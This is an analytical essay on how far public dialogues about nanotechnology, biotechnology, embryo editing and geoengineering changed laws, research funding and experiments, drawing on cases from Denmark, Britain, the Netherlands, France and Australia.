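Krabbenborg blames the "deficit model" of communication, which assumes that the public's main problem is a lack of scientific knowledge. She accepts that the dialogue partly succeeded in raising awareness. Even that is uncertain, because the ten per cent figure could include the effect of ordinary news coverage. One member of the committee, a scholar of science and society, had objected to its focus on numbers, but the chairman saw himself as a process manager who should have no opinion on nanotechnology. Krabbenborg argues that a neutral chairman still makes choices, and that the choice to count audiences instead of arguments had greater consequences than an opinion would have had.

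### Money for risk research

The Dutch did change the research itself, but through a national programme, NanoNextNL, which ran from 2010 to 2016. It devoted about 15 per cent of its budget to risk analysis and technology assessment and made them its first theme. Doctoral students in physics or chemistry had to take some training in these subjects. The courses were popular, but only a few enthusiasts managed to include such research in their theses.

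Nanopodium cannot have been the origin of this arrangement, because the programme began before the dialogue's report came out. The programme's predecessor, NanoNed, had included technology assessment since 2005, with social scientists holding workshops for researchers and firms on topics such as drug delivery. The scientists were willing to keep funding this work, which is fair evidence that they found it useful. However, the public had no role in it, and nobody has shown that it led a laboratory to abandon or redirect a line of research.

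### From nanobots to nanoparticles

At first, the arguments about nanotechnology went well beyond toxicity. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described the danger of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, which became famous as "grey goo". In the early 2000s an American programme promised to enhance human abilities by combining nanotechnology with biology and computing. Nerlich (2018) recalls that nanobots still dominated pictures of the field around 2005. When she searched a science photo library thirteen years later, she found a few nanobots among many nanoparticles and nanotubes.

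The official debates moved in the same direction. The CNDP organised its debate around the balance of risks and benefits, and the Dutch sounding board on risk had a clearer task than the dialogue on ethics. Krabbenborg, following earlier work by Arie Rip and Siebe Talma, suggests this happened because societies have examples, methods and professions for dealing with toxic substances. People can take a worry about nanosilver to a toxicologist and then to a regulator, but they have no established place to take a worry that cheap sensors will change what patients owe their insurers.

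Nico Jaspers, a political scientist, considers the outcome a success. He argues that early work on regulation, stakeholder involvement and gradual new rules avoided public polarisation and promoted the responsible development of nanotechnologies. He gives much of the credit to lessons from the conflict over modified crops. However, Seifert's final report to the FWF finds that debates on nanotechnology, unlike those on genetic engineering, stayed largely within specialised policy circles. The new rules are real, but the lack of polarisation is weaker evidence of success, because there was little for good policy to prevent if most people never took much notice.

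Others see the narrowing as closure, in which officials decided which questions were legitimate before the public could ask its own. VivAgora criticised the French debate for this. Disputes about toxicity quickly become disputes between experts, which most people cannot follow. Participants at VivAgora's own meetings in Grenoble in 2006 had also wanted to discuss privacy, the purpose of nanotechnology and whom it was for.

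VivAgora's later experience complicates this criticism. In 2013 it helped launch NanoRESP, a forum in which 40 to 50 producers, distributors, users and consumers met four times a year. No ministry set the question, yet the forum spent most of its time on the safety of particles in products, such as the silver that washes out of textiles and ends up in sewage sludge on fields. Toxicity was the subject on which manufacturers and consumer organisations both had something to say. The largest environmental groups stayed away, presumably because they distrusted the industrial partners, and their absence probably narrowed the agenda further.

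So the narrowing had practical advantages and was partly spontaneous. It gave regulators a problem they could solve, and it did not harm people who were worried about particles. But no other body took up the remaining questions, so citizens who wanted to know why public money should go into human enhancement, for example, had no committee to ask.

### The wider record

Outside the national dialogues, results have been limited. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. A European project later surveyed 304 people in the field. Only about half had heard of the code, and 21 per cent of those who answered the relevant question reported that their organisations had implemented it. Respondents said it was hard to put into practice and nobody enforced it.

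Researchers have written much about what RRI should be and have run many experiments with it in laboratories, but few have studied its effects. Grunwald concluded in 2011 that ethical and social reflection had not directly influenced the research agenda of nanotechnology. It had influenced the conditions surrounding the research, mainly by bringing more money to toxicology and the social sciences. This helps explain his 2017 proposal with Coenen to tie dialogue to core policy processes. Britain had offered one model in 2008, when its engineering research council held a public dialogue before funding projects on nanotechnology in healthcare.

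The idea that research should respond to the public remained vague even among people who worked with it. *'There is nothing nano-specific here' (2022)* analyses a dialogue that an EU project held in Brussels in April 2018. The 29 participants were supposed to work out what responsiveness meant for nanotechnology, and the organisers identified five meanings in their conversations. Some thought that science responds to society when scientists improve their tests and the public adapts to the results, while others thought it does so when consumers buy the product. A campaigner mostly wanted society to set the direction. Participants usually passed over these differences, and the organisers sent the European Commission a note that recommended, among other things, a culture of trust and learning. Eight of the 29 came from industry and only one was there as an ordinary citizen, so the event is a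 poor guide to public opinion, though a better one to how professionals avoid disagreement.

### Advice for later fields

Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, call this habit the "conversational mode", a term from a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology that Shelley-Egan took part in between 2006 and 2009. Anyone can join a conversation and nobody has to win it, because no decision follows that would benefit some people and disadvantage others. Ethics then becomes a common language for expressing concern without anyone having to give anything up, and objections serious enough to stop a line of research are unlikely to come to light.

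This diagnosis fits Nanopodium very well. It fits the NanoKommission less neatly, because its members negotiated texts that a ministry received. It does not fit PMO, whose members refused the conversation and made the conflict public. But they had no decision to contest, so they could only stop the meetings.

Shelley-Egan and De Jong also warn later fields against focusing on novelty. Promoters of nanotechnology told investors that it was revolutionary but told worried citizens that it was nothing unusual. Ethicists also had reasons to call it new, since novelty attracts funding. Many of them focused on distant scenarios and neglected what was already happening. Shelley-Egan and De Jong recommend examining the present, including which projects receive money, who is making promises and whether those promises are credible. They also recommend discussing applications separately, because an antibacterial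 coating and a smaller computer chip have little in common except their scale.

They recognise the opposite danger, that people who expect old problems to recur will miss a new one. They stress continuity because of where they think the current debate goes wrong, and they acknowledge that genuine breaks with the past may require new ethical ideas. Researchers on quantum technology have begun to take up such advice. *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies (2025)* describes work that draws on nanotechnology, classical computing and AI to find out which ethical questions are really different.

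The lesson of the firmest results in nanotechnology, the French register and the money for risk research, will be hard to transfer to quantum technology. Those results concerned particles that might poison people, and regulators already knew how to handle poisons. Shelley-Egan and De Jong point out that early discussion of quantum technology has been mostly about economic and national competitiveness. Toxicologists have little to offer there, so organisers who want a dialogue to change something will have to target the budgets and strategies themselves.

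## Did legislators act on public dialogues about biotechnology?

The organisers of the nanotechnology dialogues rarely had a bill or a budget to influence. Biotechnology offers more direct tests of the link that Coenen and Grunwald proposed, because several panels and consultations took place while ministers or members of parliament were considering a particular decision. In some of these cases the eventual law was close to what the public had asked for, but it is harder to establish whether the public's advice was the reason.

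### Denmark, 1987: no money for fabulous beasts

At Danish consensus conferences, a citizens' panel questions experts and writes a report over four days. Organisers try to hold the conferences several months before parliament has to deal with the subject, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*.

The Danish Board of Technology held its first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, in 1987. That spring, the research committee of the Danish parliament was revising a government plan to spend 500 million kroner on biotechnology research. Parliament backed the programme but barred it from funding the genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals. Accounts of the Danish model often attribute this restriction to the conference.

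The parliamentary record leaves some doubt about whether the conference influenced the restriction. The committee set it out on 7 May in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), limiting work on higher animals to experiments on cells. The committee acknowledged letters from an engineers' association and the environmental group NOAH but did not mention the conference, and the panel may not have met by then.

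NOAH had written on 10 March, asking the committee to reserve public money for neglected subjects such as ecology and vaccines for poor countries. It argued that gene therapy and fetal genetics needed no special support because their prestige would attract enough money. At least one organisation had therefore already asked parliament for something similar, though for a different reason. Danish politicians were also cautious about the technology before any panel advised them. In 1986 parliament passed a law on gene technology. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that it prohibited the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a special case.

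At the final reading on 21 May, two supporters of the programme welcomed the restriction without crediting the conference (Folketinget, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram*, 1987). The Social Democrat Jytte Hilden said the restriction had come about partly because members had had time to discuss the subject. She recalled meetings around the country where the thought of fantastic animals had terrified audiences. Rahbæk Møller, the Socialist who chaired the committee, said nobody now had to fear that the programme would create fabulous beasts.

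Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, whose small left-wing party opposed the programme, brought up the conference, which she said the Board had just held. She told the chamber that the participants had disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts after researchers and industry left so many questions unanswered. She wanted parliament to pay for public debate first and then decide what research to support. Parliament went ahead with the programme, so the only argument in the debate that openly relied on the conference failed.

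The conference may still have contributed to the general unease that Hilden described. The government wanted to strengthen research and needed votes from other parties because it had no majority, so giving up experiments on whole animals was a small concession.

Members had more trouble changing what the programme would support. They had added ecological research and studies of the consequences of biotechnology, but the education minister, Bertel Haarder, had invited applications about nine months earlier, before parliament had seen the plan. Møller asked what would happen to researchers who had not known these subjects would qualify. Haarder proposed that the committee running the programme consider reserving some money for them. The answer made Hilden so nervous that she asked to send the whole proposal back to committee, and the chair suspended the sitting. Parliament could enforce a ban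 by refusing to pay, but a new priority depended on officials who had already sorted the applications.

### Food irradiation and the view from parliament

The Board's conference on food irradiation, from 22 to 24 May 1989, had a more direct connection to parliament. The Board organised it with parliament's research committee, in a hall of the parliament building. Irradiation exposes food to ionising radiation to kill insects and microbes. Parliament decided on a policy against irradiating food, except for dry spices, and Denmark has kept to it.

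Denmark's exception probably predated the conference, which makes this a less clear success than it appears. In June 1989 a British minister gave the House of Commons a list of countries that approved irradiation, recorded in Hansard's *Food irradiation*, and Denmark's entry consisted of spices and herbs. Denmark could hardly have passed a new rule and had British officials record it within a month of the conference.

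The conference may still have been useful. On the same list, Belgium allowed irradiated potatoes, strawberries, onions, garlic and shallots, and France allowed several of these too. If the Danish government was considering doing the same, the panel may have helped to stop it. Danish restraint has since come to look less unusual, because the EU-wide list includes only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, according to EFSA, the EU's food safety authority. Member states may authorise other foods at national level.

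To find out what legislators thought, Simon Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some of them at length for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998). He also used a representative poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them. He also thought participation was more likely to work in a country with a strong and articulate civil society, where organisations can take up a panel's report and press for it.

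*The Danish Board of Technology* (Heierbacher) gives figures from an unnamed European study, which may well be Joss's. Three quarters of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 per cent of the members who knew about them, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to debates, laws, guidelines or other initiatives in parliament. Politicians may forget where an idea came from, as the TAMI participants warned, but most members did not credit the conferences with even occasional influence.

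Heierbacher also found that the Board struggled with the timing that the model depends on. Some reports arrived years before parliament considered the subject and others a few months after it had decided. Politicians rarely requested the projects, and few came to the meetings at which the Board presented results. Heierbacher gives one more example of success, a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants, and attributes it partly to a conference. Heierbacher does not name an act, so the claim is difficult to check.

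The early conference also did not settle the Danish argument about genetically modified crops. Sixteen years later, Borch and Rasmussen (2003), in *Debating the future of genetically modified plants*, described a deadlock between experts and campaigners, with the public looking on. When they tried to bring the two sides together for their own study, they struggled to find a campaign group willing to attend, because the groups suspected that the project favoured the technology.

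### GM Nation? and the maize that nobody grew

In 1998 the British government began field trials of several genetically modified (GM) crops that tolerate weedkillers, to see how growing them would affect wildlife. Campaigners attacked the sites, and police arrested some of them. In 2001 an official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, called for "an open and inclusive process" to decide whether farmers should grow the trial crops commercially. The minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, agreed in July 2002 and promised to listen. The government pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). A review of the science and a study of the economics accompanied the process.

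The organisers of GM Nation? tried hard to let ordinary people set the agenda. Late in 2002 they held nine workshops with 16 to 20 participants each, eight of them for people with no particular involvement in the subject, and used the results to design the debate. The debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six large national meetings, and councils and voluntary groups organised hundreds of smaller ones. Perhaps 20,000 people took part in all. The website had 24,000 visitors, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires.

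As a check on these self-selected audiences, the organisers recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population. The group met twice, two weeks apart, and kept diaries in between of what they read and discussed.

According to the Open University's summary, the final report concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM and that there was little support for growing the crops soon. Participants also distrusted the government and multinational companies.

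Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe their evaluation of the debate in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. They observed the meetings, distributed questionnaires, interviewed members of the steering board and commissioned a national opinion survey with the same attitude questions that participants had answered. They worked unpaid because the debate's budget did not cover an evaluation, and the board's chairman said he had seen no sign of enthusiasm for one in government. They found that most participants enjoyed the events and thought them fair, but were more hostile to GM food than the general public. The evaluators had good reason to report this, although it gave ministers an argument for discounting the debate's result. FoodNavigator covered the finding in *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* on 19 February 2004, less than three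 weeks before the government announced its decision.

On 9 March Beckett told the House of Commons that the government saw no scientific case for a blanket ban. It approved in principle, subject to conditions, the growing of one crop, a maize that the German company Bayer wanted to sell. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape as they had been grown in the trials, because the trials had found fewer weeds and insects in those fields than in conventional ones. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy, with "no clear input from the debate results". One of the steering board's own tests of success was whether anyone could reasonably say that its report had influenced government, and it largely failed this test.

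Yet British farmers did not grow the maize. Bayer withdrew it at the end of March, complaining that the conditions and the delay they would cause made it uneconomic. The company also faced a poor market. Supermarkets had already removed GM products from their shelves, and since 1999 five EU countries, including Denmark, had been voting together to block new approvals.

A company's commercial decision brought what happened in the fields into line with the public's wishes in GM Nation?, so comparing only those two things would make the debate look more successful than it was. The government had planned the opposite, whereas in the drone case the ministry had planned the matching rules before its panel met. The debate might have contributed indirectly if it strengthened the case for conditions or confirmed to Bayer that shoppers would refuse the product. But surveys had shown strong opposition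 for years, and the commission that proposed the debate was separately advising ministers on how to protect conventional farmers.

The order of events also weakened the debate. The public meetings ended in July 2003, and the results of the field trials came out in October. Because participants had not seen the evidence the government was waiting for, ministers could reasonably give more weight to the later findings. The public had also raised questions about corporate power and trust, which an ecological trial could not address and a licensing decision left little room to consider.

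### Mitochondrial donation: a vote after a dialogue

Mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. An estimated one in 200 children born in Britain each year has some form of mitochondrial DNA disorder, though many have a mild form or no symptoms, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2014).

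Two techniques can help a woman avoid passing on the disease by using an egg from a donor with healthy mitochondria. In *maternal spindle transfer*, doctors remove the donor's chromosomes from her egg, replace them with the mother's, and then fertilise the egg. In *pronuclear transfer*, they fertilise the mother's egg first and then move the parents' genetic material into a fertilised donor egg. The child inherits nearly all its DNA from the parents and a tiny part from the donor. Critics objected that this would alter the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their descendants.

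British law prohibited using these techniques in treatment, but Parliament had amended it in 2008 so that ministers could later permit them by regulation if both houses approved. In 2012 the government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, to find out what the public thought.

The HFEA dealt with some of the weaknesses of GM Nation? by combining five methods. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015), 30 people of varied age, income and family circumstances attended workshops in three cities. They met twice so that the organisers could compare their first reactions with their informed views. The HFEA also surveyed about a thousand people, held open meetings, talked to a small group of patients and published a questionnaire that anybody could answer. An activist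 group could flood the questionnaire with responses, but not the survey or the workshops.

In Progress Educational Trust's *Have Your Say on Mitochondria Replacement*, a participant in one of the open meetings described three people holding a discussion while the other half of the table scrutinised them. The government had commissioned the HFEA, which had commissioned a consultancy, whose subsidiary handled part of the work. The participant thought the organisers were so anxious to look impartial that they cared more about the process than about what people said. Involve's *Mitochondria evaluation* (2013), the independent assessment, judged the consultation largely by its sponsor's aims, including helping the HFEA to understand the ethical issues. Finding a dialogue well run by those standards does not show that Parliament needed it.

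In March 2013 the HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, announced that there was "broad support" for allowing mitochondrial donation, as the Progress Educational Trust reported. In June the government decided to draft regulations. Its *Mitochondrial donation consultation* attributes this decision to the public dialogue and to the views of an expert panel on safety. Ministers then consulted on the draft. The House of Commons approved the final regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords did so three weeks later by 280 to 48.

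Under the regulations, the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle, whose team reported in 2025 that eight children had been born after pronuclear transfer. This dialogue has the most complete documentary record of any on biotechnology, running from a public exercise to a parliamentary vote and then to the technology's use.

Each step also has an explanation other than the dialogue, though. The minister Anna Soubry acknowledged in *Mitochondria replacement* (2013) that Parliament had created the power five years earlier "in anticipation of significant advances in this field". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, had published its own report in June 2012 to air the arguments before the public dialogue began, according to its *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*. The safety panel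 had found nothing to indicate that the techniques were unsafe, although it wanted more research. Patients' families and leading scientists campaigned for the change. The government would quite possibly have put similar regulations to a vote without the dialogue.

Other concerns may also have influenced the members who voted. They could vote according to conscience, and many would have had strong views about embryos or sick children regardless of the survey results. They also could not amend the text, because Parliament accepts or rejects regulations of this kind as a whole. Public comments could change the wording only earlier, when the HFEA wrote its advice and the ministry drafted the regulations.

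The dialogue's most credible effect was to make it safer for ministers to proceed. They were proposing something no country had yet explicitly legalised, and the dialogue let them answer the charge that they were acting without consulting the public. This is partly the instrumental use of participation that Owen and colleagues dislike. But the dialogue was also a risk for its sponsor. If the workshops and survey had shown firm opposition, ministers would have had to overrule a finding they had requested, in front of members with a free vote. They could easily have left the power unused for a few more years instead.

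### Genome editing: panels without a bill

The next question, whether to edit the genes of embryos, was more radical. CRISPR, a technique scientists developed in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that they can change genes directly. Editing an embryo before pregnancy could prevent a hereditary disease, and the change would pass to later generations. Calls for public engagement multiplied, and organisers in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia responded.

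The Dutch dialogue arguably had the strongest link to politics. The country's Embryo Act of 2002 prohibits using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and creating embryos for research. In 2018 eleven organisations proposed a broad public dialogue, which the health ministry welcomed and funded, according to the Rathenau Institute's *Discussing the modification of heritable DNA in embryos* (2020). Meetings around the country began in October 2019. The organisers wanted the dialogue to take place before politicians decided whether to amend the Act, according to the Rathenau Institute's *In gesprek over het aanpassen van erfelijk DNA van embryo's* (2019). They reported the results to the government and parliament.

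Researchers also surveyed 2,381 people nationally and 414 people connected with the dialogue. In the national sample, 68.6 per cent accepted editing to prevent a severe genetic disease, but only 39.7 per cent accepted it to protect against infections. This distinction is useful to legislators, who would have to write it into law.

The dialogue did not quickly lead to a new clause in the Act. Dutch politicians were still debating the Act in 2026, and the Rathenau Institute gathered the findings of this and later dialogues for them in *A Closer Look at Embryo Research* (Harmsen, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2026). Parliament was considering a large expansion of research on editing, which is different from allowing edited children.

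The delay probably has more to do with coalition politics than with the quality of the meetings. The government that funded the dialogue included the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party that opposes creating embryos for research, as well as liberal parties that favour it. A public dialogue gives coalition partners who cannot agree a respectable reason to wait. It may still improve the eventual law, but the ministry's funding is weak evidence that ministers were ready to act on the results.

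The British jury met from 13 to 16 September 2022. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), it was asked whether there are "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing the law to allow intentional editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. This wording allowed jurors to answer no, unlike many questions that ministries ask. The jury had 21 members, or 22 according to its facilitators at Involve, and all had personal experience of hereditary disease. They voted to ask the government to consider a change and made 15 recommendations on matters such as transparency and equal access to treatment, according to Reid-Kelly's *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?*.

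Choosing jurors with such experience is defensible, since they know what the diseases are like and would be the first to use the treatment, but legislators can learn little about the wider public from their vote. A jury drawn by lot from the whole population might have included people with disabilities who fear that editing will lower the value society places on them, or people with religious objections, and they might have voted differently.

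Wellcome Connecting Science, a research and education organisation, commissioned the jury and said afterwards that it would share the report with policymakers. In its *Citizens jury votes for government to begin serious discussion*, the project's leader, Anna Middleton, looked ahead to Parliament debating the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. Because no official had asked the question, ministers owed the jurors no reply, and there is no sign that Parliament has since taken up their request.

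The Australian jury is even further from a decision on editing. In June 2021, 23 citizens met in Canberra for four days. They produced twelve recommendations on heritable and non-heritable editing, embryo research and mitochondrial donation, according to the interim report, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *Genome Editing* (2021). The academics who ran the jury describe in *Genome editing formulating an Australian community response* how it contributes to decision-making, which is by identifying the policy questions that need to be addressed.

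In 2022 the Australian parliament passed a bill allowing mitochondrial donation under licence. The government had introduced the bill in March 2021, after a Senate inquiry and a separate public consultation, and three months before the jury met. The bill therefore cannot have come from the jury, although members of parliament may have read the jury's recommendations before they voted.

### When did the public's advice coincide with the law?

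The cases differ in whether a decision was pending, whether somebody in authority had asked for advice, and what ministers already wanted, which might explain their results.

| Case | Pending decision | Who asked | Ministers' earlier position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, gene technology, 1987 | A research programme | Board of Technology | Wanted the programme passed | No funds for manipulating humans or whole higher animals |
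| Denmark, irradiation, 1989 | Policy on irradiated food | Board, with a parliamentary committee | Probably allowed only spices and herbs | Much the same policy |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Whether to permit the trial crops | Government | Seemed to favour approval | One crop approved, then withdrawn by its maker |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2012 | Regulations under a 2008 power | Government, through the HFEA | Open to permission | Techniques legal from 2015 |
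| Dutch dialogue, from 2019 | Possible revision of the Embryo Act | Eleven organisations, with ministry money | Coalition divided | Still under debate in 2026 |
| Australian jury, 2021 | None on editing | Universities | No known plan on editing | No known change on editing |
| British jury, 2022 | None | Wellcome Connecting Science | No known plan | No known change |

Legislators seem to act on public dialogues almost only when they have a decision pending. The juries in Britain and Australia were as well organised as the older exercises, and in some respects better, but there was no pending vote for them to influence. The two British embryo cases make the most useful comparison because they shared the same country, Act and regulator. In 2012 Parliament had already given ministers a power to act, doctors were close to offering treatment, and a ministry was waiting for the HFEA's answer. Ten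 years later embryo editing was still too inaccurate to use in patients, so ministers could ignore the jury's report without political consequences.

However, a pending decision and an official request were not enough for GM Nation?, which also had a public pledge, far more participants than any of the other dialogues, and a formal reply from the government. Its participants disagreed with the direction ministers were leaning, and the government approved the maize anyway. The dialogue on mitochondrial donation had the same advantages, but the public's answer suited the sponsor. This fits Font and colleagues' finding that Spanish authorities mostly carried out proposals they already liked.

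None of the seven cases clearly shows a government changing its mind because of what it heard from the public. The Danish restriction of 1987 comes closest, because legislators altered a minister's proposal, but they had several sources of advice and the minister had little to lose.

The Danish case also suggests that legislators can act on public advice only if they are able to change the text. A committee that could bargain with a minority government added money for public information and limits on research within a few months. British members could only vote yes or no on regulations that officials had already written, so advice on details, such as which diseases should qualify or what a child may learn about a donor, would have reached them too late.

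Seven cases are too few to separate these conditions, especially since writers on participation remember the Danish conferences because a law followed. The Dutch revision of the Embryo Act could provide a better test because the dialogue's findings and the parties' earlier positions are public. If members of parliament accept gene-editing research for severe diseases but not for protection against infections, a researcher could look for that distinction in drafts written before October 2019, and then in the amendments and speeches that followed the meetings.

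## Have research funders changed what they support?

Public participation should have a better chance of redirecting a technology through a research funder than through a parliament. Funders always have decisions pending about their next calls for proposals and which experiments to pay for, and they can change what they support without a new law. A citizens' jury on embryo editing, by contrast, depends on a legislature taking up the subject.

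### Fifteen million pounds for nanomedicine

In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) had £15 million for research on nanotechnology in healthcare and wanted to concentrate it on one or two subjects. It consulted academics, doctors and drug companies in the usual way and identified six candidates. Its Societal Issues Panel, an advisory committee, then backed asking the public before the council chose. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council and sat on the steering committee for the public dialogue, describes the process in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* on his blog, Soft Machines.

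That spring, groups of 22 people met twice each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea to discuss the six subjects with scientists and social scientists. EPSRC staff attended too, and many participants took this as a sign that the council was serious.

Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008) reports a clear order of preference among participants in a public dialogue. They put early diagnosis first, because it would help them change how they live, and better-targeted drugs second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", devices that diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically. Participants generally wanted technologies that gave them more control over their health, and theranostics seemed to take control away. But they did not want excessive caution, which they thought could make the whole field stagnate.

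A team of about a dozen experts from universities and industry made the final recommendation. It chose the public's two favourites.

Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that the council had refused to fund some research largely because of public objections. The council disagreed. Its senior manager for nanotechnology, Blackwell (2008), replied in *Hang on a nanosecond!* that the dialogue had been one source of advice among several and that researchers could still apply for money in every area of nanotechnology. Both accounts can be true, because a scientist with a theranostic device could still seek a grant, but not from this £15 million.

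The experts published no ranking from before the workshops, so their earlier preferences can't be compared with the result, unlike those in the transport ministry's drone plan. The best substitute is Jones's remark to Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" about theranostics until the public resisted, which is fair evidence that the dialogue removed that subject from the call. It is less clear that the dialogue selected the other two, early diagnosis and drug delivery, since doctors and companies might well have picked them anyway. Jones was also close to the exercise and had reason to think well of it.

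Jack Stilgoe, then at the think-tank Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the research projects looked. EPSRC promised to brief applicants and reviewers on what participants hoped for and feared. When it announced the grants in May 2009, it emphasised that it had taken account of the public's concerns, according to a notice that Nanowerk (2009) reposted. Applying Stilgoe's test would require comparing the funded projects with those from a call that had no dialogue.

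### Did the other British dialogues matter?

Jones knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or abroad, that had tangibly determined research funding. He also said EPSRC would not repeat the exercise for every decision because it had taken so much time and money.

The British research councils held other public dialogues. In *Public Dialogue Review*, Doubleday and Teubner (2012) examined six of them in detail, mostly using the official evaluations, and recorded the level at which each had an effect.

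| Dialogue | Budget | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy research, 2007 | Not stated | A research programme |
| Nanotechnology for healthcare, 2008 | Not stated | The council's strategy and a funding call |
| Stem cells, 2008 | £300,000 | The councils' strategy |
| Synthetic biology, 2009 | £334,000 | The councils' strategy |
| Climate engineering, 2010 | £155,000 | The council's strategy and a project |
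| Environmental change, 2010 | £30,000 | A funding call |

The table's entries on funding calls are more convincing than those on strategy, because an effect on strategy can be major or minor. The cheapest dialogue influenced a funding call, and the two most expensive did not.

Doubleday and Teubner conclude that a dialogue's influence on a council is explained by the council's own conduct, not by the choice of method. The planners must time the dialogue to fit a specific decision, senior managers must support it openly, the people who will decide must attend, advisers must connect it to the council's procedures, and somebody on the staff must be able to learn from it. This is plausible and fits the nanomedicine case, but five of the six dialogues used much the same kind of workshop, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference between methods.

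Doubleday and Teubner also found that participants gave the same answers about each technology. They supported the research on the conditions that its benefits and risks were shared fairly, that companies could be partners but not set the agenda, and that regulators started work at the same time as the researchers. Doubleday and Teubner suggest that councils begin the next dialogue from these points instead of discovering them again. The repetition also suggests that the councils had found it easier to change the subject of a funding call than to change who sets the agenda.

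### A balloon, a hose and two baths of water

Climate engineering, or geoengineering, is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming. One proposal is to imitate volcanoes such as Mount Pinatubo, whose 1991 eruption put particles in the upper atmosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for two years. In 2010 the British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project at several universities, to study whether people could do the same.

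The team's engineers imagined a balloon holding up a 20-kilometre pipe. They wanted to start by pumping 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls, through a one-kilometre hose over a deserted field in Norfolk, to see how wind moved the balloon and its tether.

The research councils withheld funding for this test until an external panel had reviewed it, a procedure called a stage-gate. The team had to meet five criteria, which covered safety, legal compliance, clear communication, continuing review of future uses and impacts, and an understanding of public and stakeholder views.

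For *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) gathered the views of 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, who were recruited without being told the subject was geoengineering. The groups first learned about several ways of responding to climate change. At home, each participant explained the subject to a friend or relative. On the second day, they wrote their own questions about the balloon test and put them to an engineer from the project.

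Nearly all the participants would have allowed the pipe test if it was safe and the team was open about it. Very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. The participants thought doing so would not address the cause of climate change, and they doubted that governments that could not agree on emissions would agree on this. Some also asked why anyone would test the pipe before finding out whether the particles worked.

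The panel met in June 2011 and decided that the workshops satisfied the half of the fifth criterion that concerned the public, but it did not approve the test. It told the team to consult stakeholders such as environmental groups, plan how to inform people living nearby, and keep the wider risks and ethics under review.

In mid-September, before finishing this work, the team announced that the test would begin in October. Sixty organisations signed a petition asking the British energy and climate secretary to cancel it, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. The Canadian campaign group ETC promoted the petition and called the project "the Trojan Hose". On 29 September the funder postponed the test to allow more engagement with stakeholders.

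On 16 May 2012 the project's leader, the volcanologist Matthew Watson, announced on his blog that all the partners had agreed to call off the test. In The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012) he gave three reasons, which he described as his own. There were no international rules for such research. Somebody had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and the team had learned the details only a year into the project. And discussing these matters properly would take so long that the results would come too late to help the project.

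### What stopped the SPICE test?

People close to the project disagree about which reason mattered most. Pidgeon and colleagues attributed the cancellation mainly to the patent. Two other scientists stressed the stage-gate in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon, complained that EPSRC had never given the go-ahead and that the team was tired of waiting. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, thought the uncleared stage-gate was reason enough to postpone.

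Participants in the public workshops were prepared to allow the test, but the workshops affected its conditions. The panel told the team to use the findings when planning its communication with local people, and the team had to keep under review the participants' question about what would happen next.

The protest came shortly before the postponement and probably made it harder for the funder to ignore its own procedure. But the panel had already asked for stakeholder consultation three months before the petition. Enforcing this condition would have meant delaying an October test even without the petition.

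The patent explains the cancellation better than the delay. The team learned the details around the time of the postponement or later, and the research councils then began an external investigation. The application listed two team members as inventors, although they would not own the rights. Hunt said any income would go to climate charities. But the application explicitly tied the balloon to climate engineering, which undermined the argument that the project was only testing how a hose behaves in wind.

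All these objections had force because the research councils had not yet released the money. If they had released it at the start, the team could have flown the balloon in October 2011 despite the petition, and explained the patent afterwards. A long delay was enough to end the test because it was useful only while the project's modellers were still working. The case is good evidence that a funder can stop an experiment by making its money conditional, but weaker evidence for the power of any one group that opposed it.

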